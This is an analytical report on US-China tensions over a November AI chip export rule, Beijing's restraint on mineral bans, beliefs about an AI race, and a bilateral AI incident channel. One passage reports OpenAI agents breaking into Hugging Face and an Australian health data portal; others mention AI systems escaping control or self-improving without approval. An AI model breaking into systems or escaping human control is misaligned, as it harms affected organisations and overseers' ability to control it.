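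BIS may not have the legal authority to impose the whole rule. It supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress did not pass it, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law is enough. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

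### How much computing power was at stake

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If China lost both sources and replaced neither, it would have about 60% of the forecast amount, and a sixfold American advantage would become tenfold. These forecasts are rough because smuggling is unreported and Chinese companies could move some of their renting to the United States.

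Investors seemed to expect the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9%. The government's planners want developers to buy Chinese chips, so the rule partly serves their aims. But it also threatens a compromise in which they had let large companies use H200s for training, on condition that most of the chips stayed outside the mainland.

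Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how the compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two American policies. In one scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and directs Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

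| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would do limited damage to China if its chip factories expand quickly, raising the American advantage in 2030 from three times to five. If they expand slowly, strict enforcement would raise it from five times to 17. Beijing does not yet know which will happen. Access to rented chips therefore insures China against the failure of its own chip programme, and a risk-averse government should value that access more than the average outcome alone would justify. Such a government would also hesitate to provoke Washington into strict enforcement.

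Rhodium expects American policy to fall between the two scenarios, partly because US officials worry about Chinese retaliation. If that is right, Beijing gets some benefit from its mineral controls even while they are suspended.

### From the threat to the extension

On 17 November China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" but named none. MOFCOM said the rule went against understandings between the two presidents and asked for talks. It then warned, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. MOFCOM also said the rule threatened the stability of chip supply chains, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*.

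The most important of those understandings appears to be unwritten. The Business Times describes it as a bargain in which Washington held back from new technology restrictions and China allowed exports of critical minerals. Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole, so it could argue that it had kept its side. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought much would depend on whether Beijing accepted that description. MOFCOM publicly rejected it, but in the following days Beijing acted as though the bargain still held.

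Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Xi met him at the airport. Xi had never done this for another foreign leader, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The chip rule came into force the next day, when the two held talks. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, and neither did Trump in his opening remarks. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, to stop them from escalating.

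The summit produced little on trade. The leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. Their officials had been negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods, but the first official accounts gave no start date for the cuts, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

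China also got no public relief from chip restrictions. Trump told Fox News that week that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He added that China would make its own chips if America refused to sell.

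On 23 November, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They were its first additions since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. One of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. An anonymous source said Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted chips and promised to challenge the listing.

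Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Trump had lobbied for his return.

On 24 November MOFCOM extended the gallium suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 aircraft from Boeing, the manufacturer's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's reinstatement but might have announced it a few days early as a message to Trump.

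Relations worsened again almost immediately. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that total tariffs would stay within the levels agreed in the truce. In response, MOFCOM called for dialogue and reserved the right to act. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

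China did announce export controls on humanoid robots on 30 November. The controls may have been partly a response to Washington, but robots are not an input for training AI models. In early December the gallium ban and the October 2025 rare-earth controls were still suspended.

### What Chinese researchers said

Zhou Mi, who works at MOFCOM's research academy, gave the fullest explanation. He told Bloomberg that Beijing wanted to uphold the presidents' consensus and recognised that American agencies had "different practices", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). He said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. China had "many options", he said, and its response would depend on the harm to Chinese interests, especially companies. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export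 control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou described the extended suspension as a sign of goodwill and flexibility.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce so that the dispute would not destroy the truce. He denied that Beijing was rewarding Huang's return and said it "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

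None of the three speaks for the leadership. Zhou's employer belongs to the ministry that issued the extension, so he probably knows how officials want to present it, but their actual reasons may differ. Zhao's account, in which chips and the truce are separate matters, is hard to reconcile with MOFCOM's earlier statement that the rule violated the leaders' understandings. The contradiction may be deliberate, because it lets Beijing complain that Washington broke the bargain without having to end it.

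### Four explanations for the restraint

Waiting two months did Beijing little harm. No American plant will be producing large amounts of gallium by late January, so the ban would hurt about as much then as in November. The main damage was to China's credibility. MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and Washington then put the rule into force and blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary. American officials may take the next warning less seriously.

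The explanation with the most direct support is that China feared losing the truce. The truce keeps American tariffs down and has suspended the affiliates rule, originally until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The gallium suspension now expires soon after the truce ends on 10 January, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the two dates roughly match. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, warned before the extension that reimposing rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

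But Beijing announced its global rare-earth rule in October 2025 despite a similar fear. It may have had more to lose in 2026, or the success of that move may have persuaded officials that they could get concessions later without acting first.

A second explanation is that Beijing wanted to see how Washington would enforce the rule. The affiliates rule had applied from the day BIS issued it, whereas operators already renting chips to Chinese customers have until February to obtain a licence. BIS could approve many applications, and it accepts public comments until 19 January. In November, Beijing could not yet measure the damage, and retaliating might have made BIS less willing to approve licences. Zhou's remarks support this explanation directly. The Entity List additions are some evidence against it, since they were a form of enforcement and Beijing did not respond to them. However, they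 applied to only seven companies and came one day before the extension.

Beijing may instead have trusted Trump to restrain his own officials. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing still saw Trump as a check on hardliners. BIS publicly attributed the rule to other parts of the government, Trump supported Huang, and Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Before the trip, when reporters asked Trump about the divisions in his administration, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

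Yet Trump let the rule take effect on the day he met Xi. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft it, sat beside him at the talks. Trump's remarks the next day also left room for stopping chip sales completely. Beijing probably does not fully trust his promises, but it could still prefer dealing with him to dealing with his cabinet or with a Congress that the Democrats will control from January.

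The last and weakest of the four explanations is the Communist Party congress of 2027, at which most observers expect Xi to secure a fourth term. Bloomberg argues that he wants stable relations with Washington while he prepares for it, and that purges of senior officials are taking up his attention. On the day of the gallium extension, the authorities placed another member of the Politburo under investigation. A trade war would threaten growth at a bad time. But Xi might also fear looking weak before the congress, which would give him a reason to retaliate. The congress could help explain a general preference for calm, but it does little to explain why Beijing chose this response to this rule.

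The truce and the 90-day period before enforcement together explain the timing best. The truce gave Beijing a reason not to retaliate in November, and the 90 days gave it reason to think it could decide later. Trump's position probably made waiting more attractive, but it cannot explain why Beijing kept waiting after he failed to stop the rule.

### What would separate them

All four explanations predict an extension in November, so that decision cannot show which is right. They differ on what Beijing would do in other circumstances.

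| What happens next | Fear of losing the truce | Waiting for enforcement | Trust in Trump | Party congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides renew the truce, but BIS refuses most licences | Restraint | Retaliation | Restraint, unless Trump supports the refusals | Restraint |
| The truce ends, but BIS approves most licences | Retaliation | Restraint | Depends on whether Trump ended it | Restraint |
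| Trump endorses tighter chip rules that have not yet taken effect, and the truce survives | Restraint | Restraint | Retaliation | Restraint |

The explanations may be harder to tell apart in practice. If the truce ended and BIS also refused most licences, retaliation would fit the first two equally well. Beijing could also retaliate over something else, such as the new tariffs.

The gallium suspension ends on 27 January, three weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. If Beijing is waiting to see how BIS enforces the rule, it should extend the suspension again, even if the truce is in trouble. Letting the ban return then, before BIS has decided many applications, would suggest that enforcement was never Beijing's main concern.

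Washington may also be able to detect unannounced retaliation, such as slower licensing of gallium, germanium and antimony. If American customers began to wait longer than European ones soon after 16 November, that would be better evidence than a fall in shipments, which could have other causes.

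## How Beijing judges what an American AI lead would mean

Beijing lost little by waiting two months after the November chip rule if AI is one important technology among several, but the delay might matter a great deal if a short American lead could become permanent. China's leaders have never said publicly how likely they think that is, so outsiders have to infer it from the leaders' plans, spending and choices.

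### A general technology or a race

One belief is that AI resembles electricity. Countries gain from AI when factories, hospitals and offices learn to use it, which takes years and depends on much more than having the best model. A country whose models are eight months behind loses some sales and efficiency, but it can still overtake a leader that adopts AI slowly.

The other belief is that AI is a race with a finish line, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and the successors do it faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that this cycle could spread from software to the design and production of chips. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological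 progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Suppose American developers reach the point where AI triples their research speed, and Chinese developers are eight months behind. In those eight months, the Americans make as much progress as they would previously have made in 24. When the Chinese developers reach the same point, they also speed up and need eight months to make the same progress. The lag is still eight months, but the gap in ability during those months is three times as large.

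Faster research therefore makes a lead permanent only if the follower cannot speed up as much, perhaps because it has fewer chips, or if the leader uses the temporary gap to hold the follower back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to get one's way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible. Among other things, the leader would have to reduce the harm from a nuclear counter-attack to a level it could accept. Other sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that spies would soon erase any lead, or that new ideas would still have to pass through slow procurement and production.

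The belief that one country can decisively win the AI race is common in Washington but much rarer in Beijing. CSIS summarised the thinking of strategic planners in Washington as a view that the first country to build human-level AI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty".

### What Chinese plans and budgets favour

The main policy document is the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025, which calls for the use of AI across industry, science, public services and government. It aims for AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (Rhodium Group gives 2029 for the second target, but the Chinese text says 2030.) Rhodium Group considers the targets vague and hard to measure. They are still informative because they concern how widely AI is used, not how capable the best model is. The Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan use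 the language of competition, but they call for seizing the "commanding heights" in AI's industrial applications.

Leaders' statements mostly point the same way. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. The most quoted exception came from an April 2023 Politburo meeting, which urged officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, or general-purpose AI. The text does not make clear which is meant, and readers who expect a race are likely to choose the first translation.

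Some advisers know the argument about self-improvement. In March 2024 Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, joined Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xi has since said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. These statements express a fear of losing control of AI, not of American dominance. Racing to catch up would do little to ease that fear, since a Chinese system could escape control too.

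State spending is harder to interpret. China's third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion. The two overlap, and they exclude spending by local governments and by companies such as Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Chips are useful on either view of AI. But a chip factory takes years to build and improve, so the emphasis on chips suggests that officials expect the contest to last well into the 2030s.

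China's plan for public computing capacity was also modest. In 2022 the government launched a national network to share computing power between regions, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. CSIS projected that five American companies would have the equivalent of about 8,840 exaflops by the end of 2024, roughly 30 times as much, though the two figures may not count calculations at the same precision. A network that links many sites is also better suited to serving many ordinary users than to a single very large training run.

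China's shortage of chips could also explain this evidence. A government that believed in the AI race but could not win it might still talk about applications, and Rhodium Group attributes China's focus on deployment largely to American export controls. Cases where Beijing had a choice help show whether it is acting from belief or necessity.

Beijing turned away most of the Nvidia H200 chips it could have bought, in order to help Huawei. A government that expected the AI contest to end within a few years would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing also proposed automatic licences for Chinese companies that publish their largest models. Officials would be unlikely to let developers give away a model's weights if they thought those weights could decide who dominates the century.

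### Is China starting to race?

Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from subsidies and light regulation if Washington believes it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also find less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race.

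The best evidence on the other side comes from companies. In a July 2026 memo to employees, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), reaffirmed that the company was pursuing AGI, and Rhodium Group adds that DeepSeek has the same mission. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, describing AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. NBC News soon reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Founders have an incentive to talk this way because it attracts researchers and investors. Chinese officials do hear the argument at home, but these statements don't show that they accept it.

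Rhodium Group thinks China has put deployment first without giving up on frontier AI. It also described an intensifying "cyber arms race" and expected China to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model within months. Mythos can find and exploit unknown security flaws on a large scale. China could therefore try to keep up in hacking even if it isn't racing for superintelligence.

Several Chinese decisions in 2026 gave frontier AI more weight, including the H200 quotas for training, the proposed licences for the largest models and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus. They suggest that officials now think advanced AI is worth guarding. But each was limited in scope, and together they do not look like a crash programme.

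CSIS, reasoning as an imagined Chinese planner, suggested that Beijing might disguise large computing clusters among aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, and that Washington might discover a breakthrough one to two years late. It presented this as a likely strategy, not as something anyone had observed. The idea is almost impossible to refute, because a lack of visible clusters would count as a sign of concealment.

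The public evidence is consistent with Beijing expecting most of AI's value to come from wide use and seeing a decisive American lead as a less likely danger. That would explain why it waited in November. But a risk-averse government could quickly stop waiting if the danger began to look real.

Beijing also might not distinguish much between a breakthrough by an American company and one by the American state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as part of American state power, according to a study quoted by Patell and Guest. A breakthrough by OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore alarm Beijing without any decision by the Pentagon.

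### Why a lagging state might act first

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known argument that a state lagging in AI would try to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta.

Scholars of war have long studied why a weaker country may prefer a fight now to submission later. A rival that expects to become much stronger can promise not to abuse its future power, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply this problem to AI. They conclude that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert measures and escalating if those failed. Because every leading state would face the same threat, none could safely try to win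 outright. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They also explain why neither side might slow down voluntarily. Officials who consider defeat unacceptable could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI, they write in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A lagging state could therefore fear both that an American project might succeed and give Washington lasting dominance, and that it might fail and leave nobody in control.

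Critics have attacked almost every step of this argument. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to act. Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would stop a rival's programme or only delay it. Above all, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. In the debate over how likely preventive conflict is, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme and a RAND paper by Burdette and colleagues at the other.

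The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI, in which case a lagging state would have less to fear. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear can still make a government act hastily in a crisis. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. They think preventive action would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

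Economic measures are a much safer way to act early, but a poor way to stop a project close to success. A year without Chinese gallium did not halt an American training run, and magnet shortages affected carmakers long before they could have affected a data centre. If Beijing believed a decisive American lead was two years away, it could use mineral restrictions to demand concessions on chips or AI development, but a ban imposed two months before that lead would come too late to do much.

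### Could Washington reassure Beijing?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it led in AI, could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made doing so easy. They call this policy "restraint" and say governments should compare it with the alternatives, but they do not claim it is the best way to prevent war.

Promises face two difficulties. The first is that the balance of power would change so much. A promise is believable if the leader would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a treaty would cost the United States $200 billion in lost trade and trust. That could deter it from seizing an advantage worth $150 billion, but not one worth $5 trillion. Patell and Guest expect AI to increase the potential gains in this way, since rapid growth could make today's large sums look trivial.

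The other difficulty is that governments and their aims change. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump has two years left in office. Even if Xi believes him, the assurance does not cover the next president, who might have far more capable AI.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure of the danger. China would be in serious trouble only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States obtains it, and Washington then uses it to threaten China's survival. Suppose officials in Beijing put those chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the one before has happened. The overall chance would then be 6%. If Washington reduced the last figure from 40% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 1.5%, which might be low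 enough for a cautious government to keep waiting, even with some doubt about American intentions.

The paper divides the available measures into costly signals, such as public pledges that America would damage its reputation by breaking, and "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how a model behaves. Public pledges are the easiest measure to adopt and probably the weakest. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

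The Trump administration has given Beijing reason to worry by announcing that it wants "global AI dominance" and by tightening its chip controls again in November. But it has also sold China H200 chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion and worry less.

### Slowing American laboratories by slowing China

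Some Americans who want to slow AI development also want tighter controls on China, and they see the two as connected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe. If American developers are eight months ahead and spend six on extra safety work, their lead shrinks to two. If Washington first extends the lead to 14 months, they can do the same work and stay eight months ahead. Earlier estimates suggest that protecting American models from distillation could add about half a year to the lead.

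Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not taking preventive action while the lead grows, and on Washington using that lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration would do so. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If Washington followed that approach, it would use its lead to go faster. Opponents of AI regulation also cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

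The plan must look worse to Beijing. China would immediately lose chips and access to foreign data centres, while the American slowdown would come later and might never happen. Chinese officials would also struggle to verify the slowdown, because American laboratories often keep their strongest models in-house. As far as is publicly known, the Chinese government has not answered this argument directly. But MOFCOM already describes chip controls as breaches of the two presidents' understandings, so it is unlikely to accept a new control just because its supporters call it a safety measure.

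Beijing would have less reason to object if Washington slowed its own developers without first tightening controls on China. Some Democrats want a slowdown. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese ban on mineral exports at that moment could hurt China's interests by helping Ansari's opponents present a pause as surrender.

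A mutual slowdown would be fairer, but each side would need to check that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits could last indefinitely anyway, since better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They consider joint safety research more realistic, because it could help even if every other agreement failed.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

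The two governments have begun to talk, though about narrower questions. They held one official meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed AI within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to link with tariffs and minerals. Beijing also now hears about AI safety from Scott Bessent, whose Treasury helped write the November chip rule.

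After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the Chinese version). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese announcement kept "AI". The two presidents also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, whereas Xi said people must always control AI (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

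The channel is meant for incidents like those in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but Beijing might not believe it.

The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The September announcements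 did not settle these details. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked who would sit at each end of the channel and whether a stolen model would count as an incident, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Such exchanges could be very useful to a cautious Chinese government, because its reaction to an American breakthrough would depend on how close it thought the breakthrough was, and test results would be better evidence than rumours. But American officials would have an equally strong reason to keep the most revealing results secret.

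The summit produced few known results. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If so, the agreement goes beyond the promise Xi and Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the new agreement in any written statement from the talks, and it is unclear whether the formal round of dialogue that the governments had announced for November took place. Trump also used the visit to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

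None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Chan thought Trump was willing to talk partly because he was confident of the American lead. Chan also considered an arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and so had little interest in an agreement that would freeze its position. He thought the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

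The dialogue has a small but fairly certain value for Beijing. It requires almost nothing from China, reduces the chance of a disastrous misunderstanding and gives Chinese officials a regular opportunity to raise chip controls. But it cannot protect China from a decisive American lead. If Beijing came to fear one, it would need a much larger bargain, and one of the few things it could offer in return would be to stop threatening to withhold minerals.

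## Comparing the options for a government that avoids risk

China's mineral restrictions helped pressure Washington to back down in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing can therefore trade them away, whereas most of its other measures have given it less to bargain with. The table compares all the measures, including the decision to wait, on five questions.

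| Measure | Harm to US AI | Harm to China | Likely American reply | Reversibility | How long the leverage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Higher prices, no known delay | Very low | Money for new plants | Easy | Years for gallium, less for germanium |
| Slow rare-earth licensing | Small so far, mostly through chipmaking equipment | Low | Complaints, price guarantees | Very easy, one licence at a time | At least until 2028 for some heavy rare earths |
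| Global rare-earth rule | Possible delays to machines and parts, never tested | Lost trust abroad | Severe, such as a 100% tariff | Easy as part of a deal | Years, but it alarms every buyer at once |
| Refusing American AI chips | Almost none | High for AI developers | Little, though Congress may end the sales | Partial, since Washington may stop selling | Short, because Nvidia has other buyers |
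| Stopping exports of older chips | Little | Moderate, with a factory short of work | European controls on Chinese-owned firms | Partial | Until customers approve other parts |
| Licensing AI models and know-how | Little while Chinese models trail | Possibly high, in lost users and investors | Tighter limits on American models | Easy for the rule, hard for lost users | Short, because models go out of date |
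| Punishing foreign companies | Almost none | Low, but high if large employers leave | Warnings to investors, matching sanctions | Easy for an investigation, slow for trust | Shrinks as companies leave |
| Waiting | None | Low, unless the American lead becomes decisive | None, though new controls may come anyway | Complete | Declines slowly as new suppliers appear |

None of these measures is known to have delayed an American training run. The rare-earth controls influenced Washington because they hurt carmakers. Beijing can therefore put pressure on the White House over chip controls by hurting industry, but it has no proven way to slow American laboratories directly.

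These options hurt different Chinese companies. When MOFCOM restricts minerals, Chinese exporters sell less but often charge more. When the government refuses Nvidia chips or delays the release of a model, it hurts the AI developers that China needs to catch up. Refusing chips makes sense as a way to support Huawei, but it is a poor way to pressure Washington.

Slow licensing is the easiest measure to reverse because officials never have to admit they started it. Until 2023, China mostly punished other countries through similarly undeclared limits on imports. The Carnegie Endowment lists limits on Norwegian salmon in 2010, Philippine bananas in 2012, Canadian canola in 2019, and Australian barley and wine in 2021.

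Beijing also has blunter options. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes putting pressure on Apple's and Tesla's Chinese operations as the easiest, and selling off US government bonds as a "scorched-earth option" that would cost China enormously. A bond sale could affect AI more directly than a magnet shortage if it raised interest rates, since American companies borrow heavily to build data centres. But it would also lower the value of China's remaining bonds.

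### Who controls the hub

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The idea comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019), which starts from the finding that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs carry much of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can watch who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

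To monitor other states or shut them out of a network, a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman compare two American cases. With its allies, the United States could monitor the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and exclude countries from it. On the internet, it could gather information without allied help, but it had no domestic institutions for forcing companies to shut other states out.

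China's rare-earth refineries meet both conditions because they are inside the country and MOFCOM's licensing system lets officials see who buys the metal and stop a sale. The global rule of October 2025 extended this authority to factories abroad, where Chinese inspectors could not easily carry out checks. Open-weight AI models have no central point of control once people have downloaded them.

Farrell and Newman were arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who think that dependence usually runs both ways and that one-sided advantages shrink as other hubs develop. Evidence from minerals partly supports each side. Germanium buyers have found other sources fairly quickly, while Japan still depends on China for some heavy rare earths more than 15 years after its first shock. Dependence does run both ways between China and the United States, because Washington controls a hub of its own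 in advanced chips. The economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci, cited in the Mint column, compare this "two-hegemon world" to mutually assured destruction. They think this arrangement deters a full break but remains fragile.

Network position can show how much each government could hurt the other. It says much less about which of them would give in.

### Threats and imposed sanctions

Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that scholars consider sanctions ineffective because they have mostly counted the failures, which would explain why governments keep using sanctions anyway. In the standard model, one government threatens to cut off trade unless another meets a demand. If the target refuses, the first government must either back down or carry out the threat. A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanctions has every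 reason to concede before they begin. Governments therefore mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already decided to resist.

Drezner tested this on 195 cases in which the United States used economic pressure for trade, labour or environmental goals. In these fields American officials must announce threats formally, so researchers can count the ones that were never carried out.

| Goal of the pressure | Success when Washington only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
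|---|---|---|
| Opening foreign markets | 56% of 71 cases | 33% of 15 cases |
| Labour standards | 58% of 26 cases | none of 7 cases |
| Environmental rules | 92% of 38 cases | 53% of 38 cases |
| All three | 67% of 135 cases | 42% of 60 cases |

These figures do not show that Beijing would do better to threaten a ban than to impose one. If Washington has already decided to accept a mineral shortage, threatening one will not change its mind.

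The cases also differ from a dispute over frontier AI because the United States was usually the stronger party and was asking for things like lower trade barriers. In *Success of economic sanctions threats* (2021), Walentek, Broere and colleagues used a wider set of cases and found that threats succeed more often when the target expects a high cost. But threats clearly outperformed imposed sanctions mainly when the two countries had close diplomatic ties and the threatening government was a democracy. Close ties help the target judge whether the threat is serious, and a democratic leader may lose votes by backing down. China and the United States lack those ties, and Xi faces no election, although nationalist opinion may also make backing down politically damaging for him.

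A typical success came in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush threatened to withhold $10 billion in loans from Israel unless it froze settlement construction. Israel was a close ally, the demand was specific, and the Israeli government eventually gave way. Authoritarian governments can succeed as well. In a footnote, Drezner counts 39 Russian uses or threats of sanctions during the 1990s, with a success rate of 59%, though Russia was mostly pressing smaller neighbours.

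In Drezner's own model, rivals that expect more conflict each fear that a concession today will weaken them in the next dispute. If the issue also cannot be divided, the model predicts that the sanctions will go into force and neither side will yield. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, had already described the resulting paradox that governments are more willing to use sanctions against the opponents least likely to give way.

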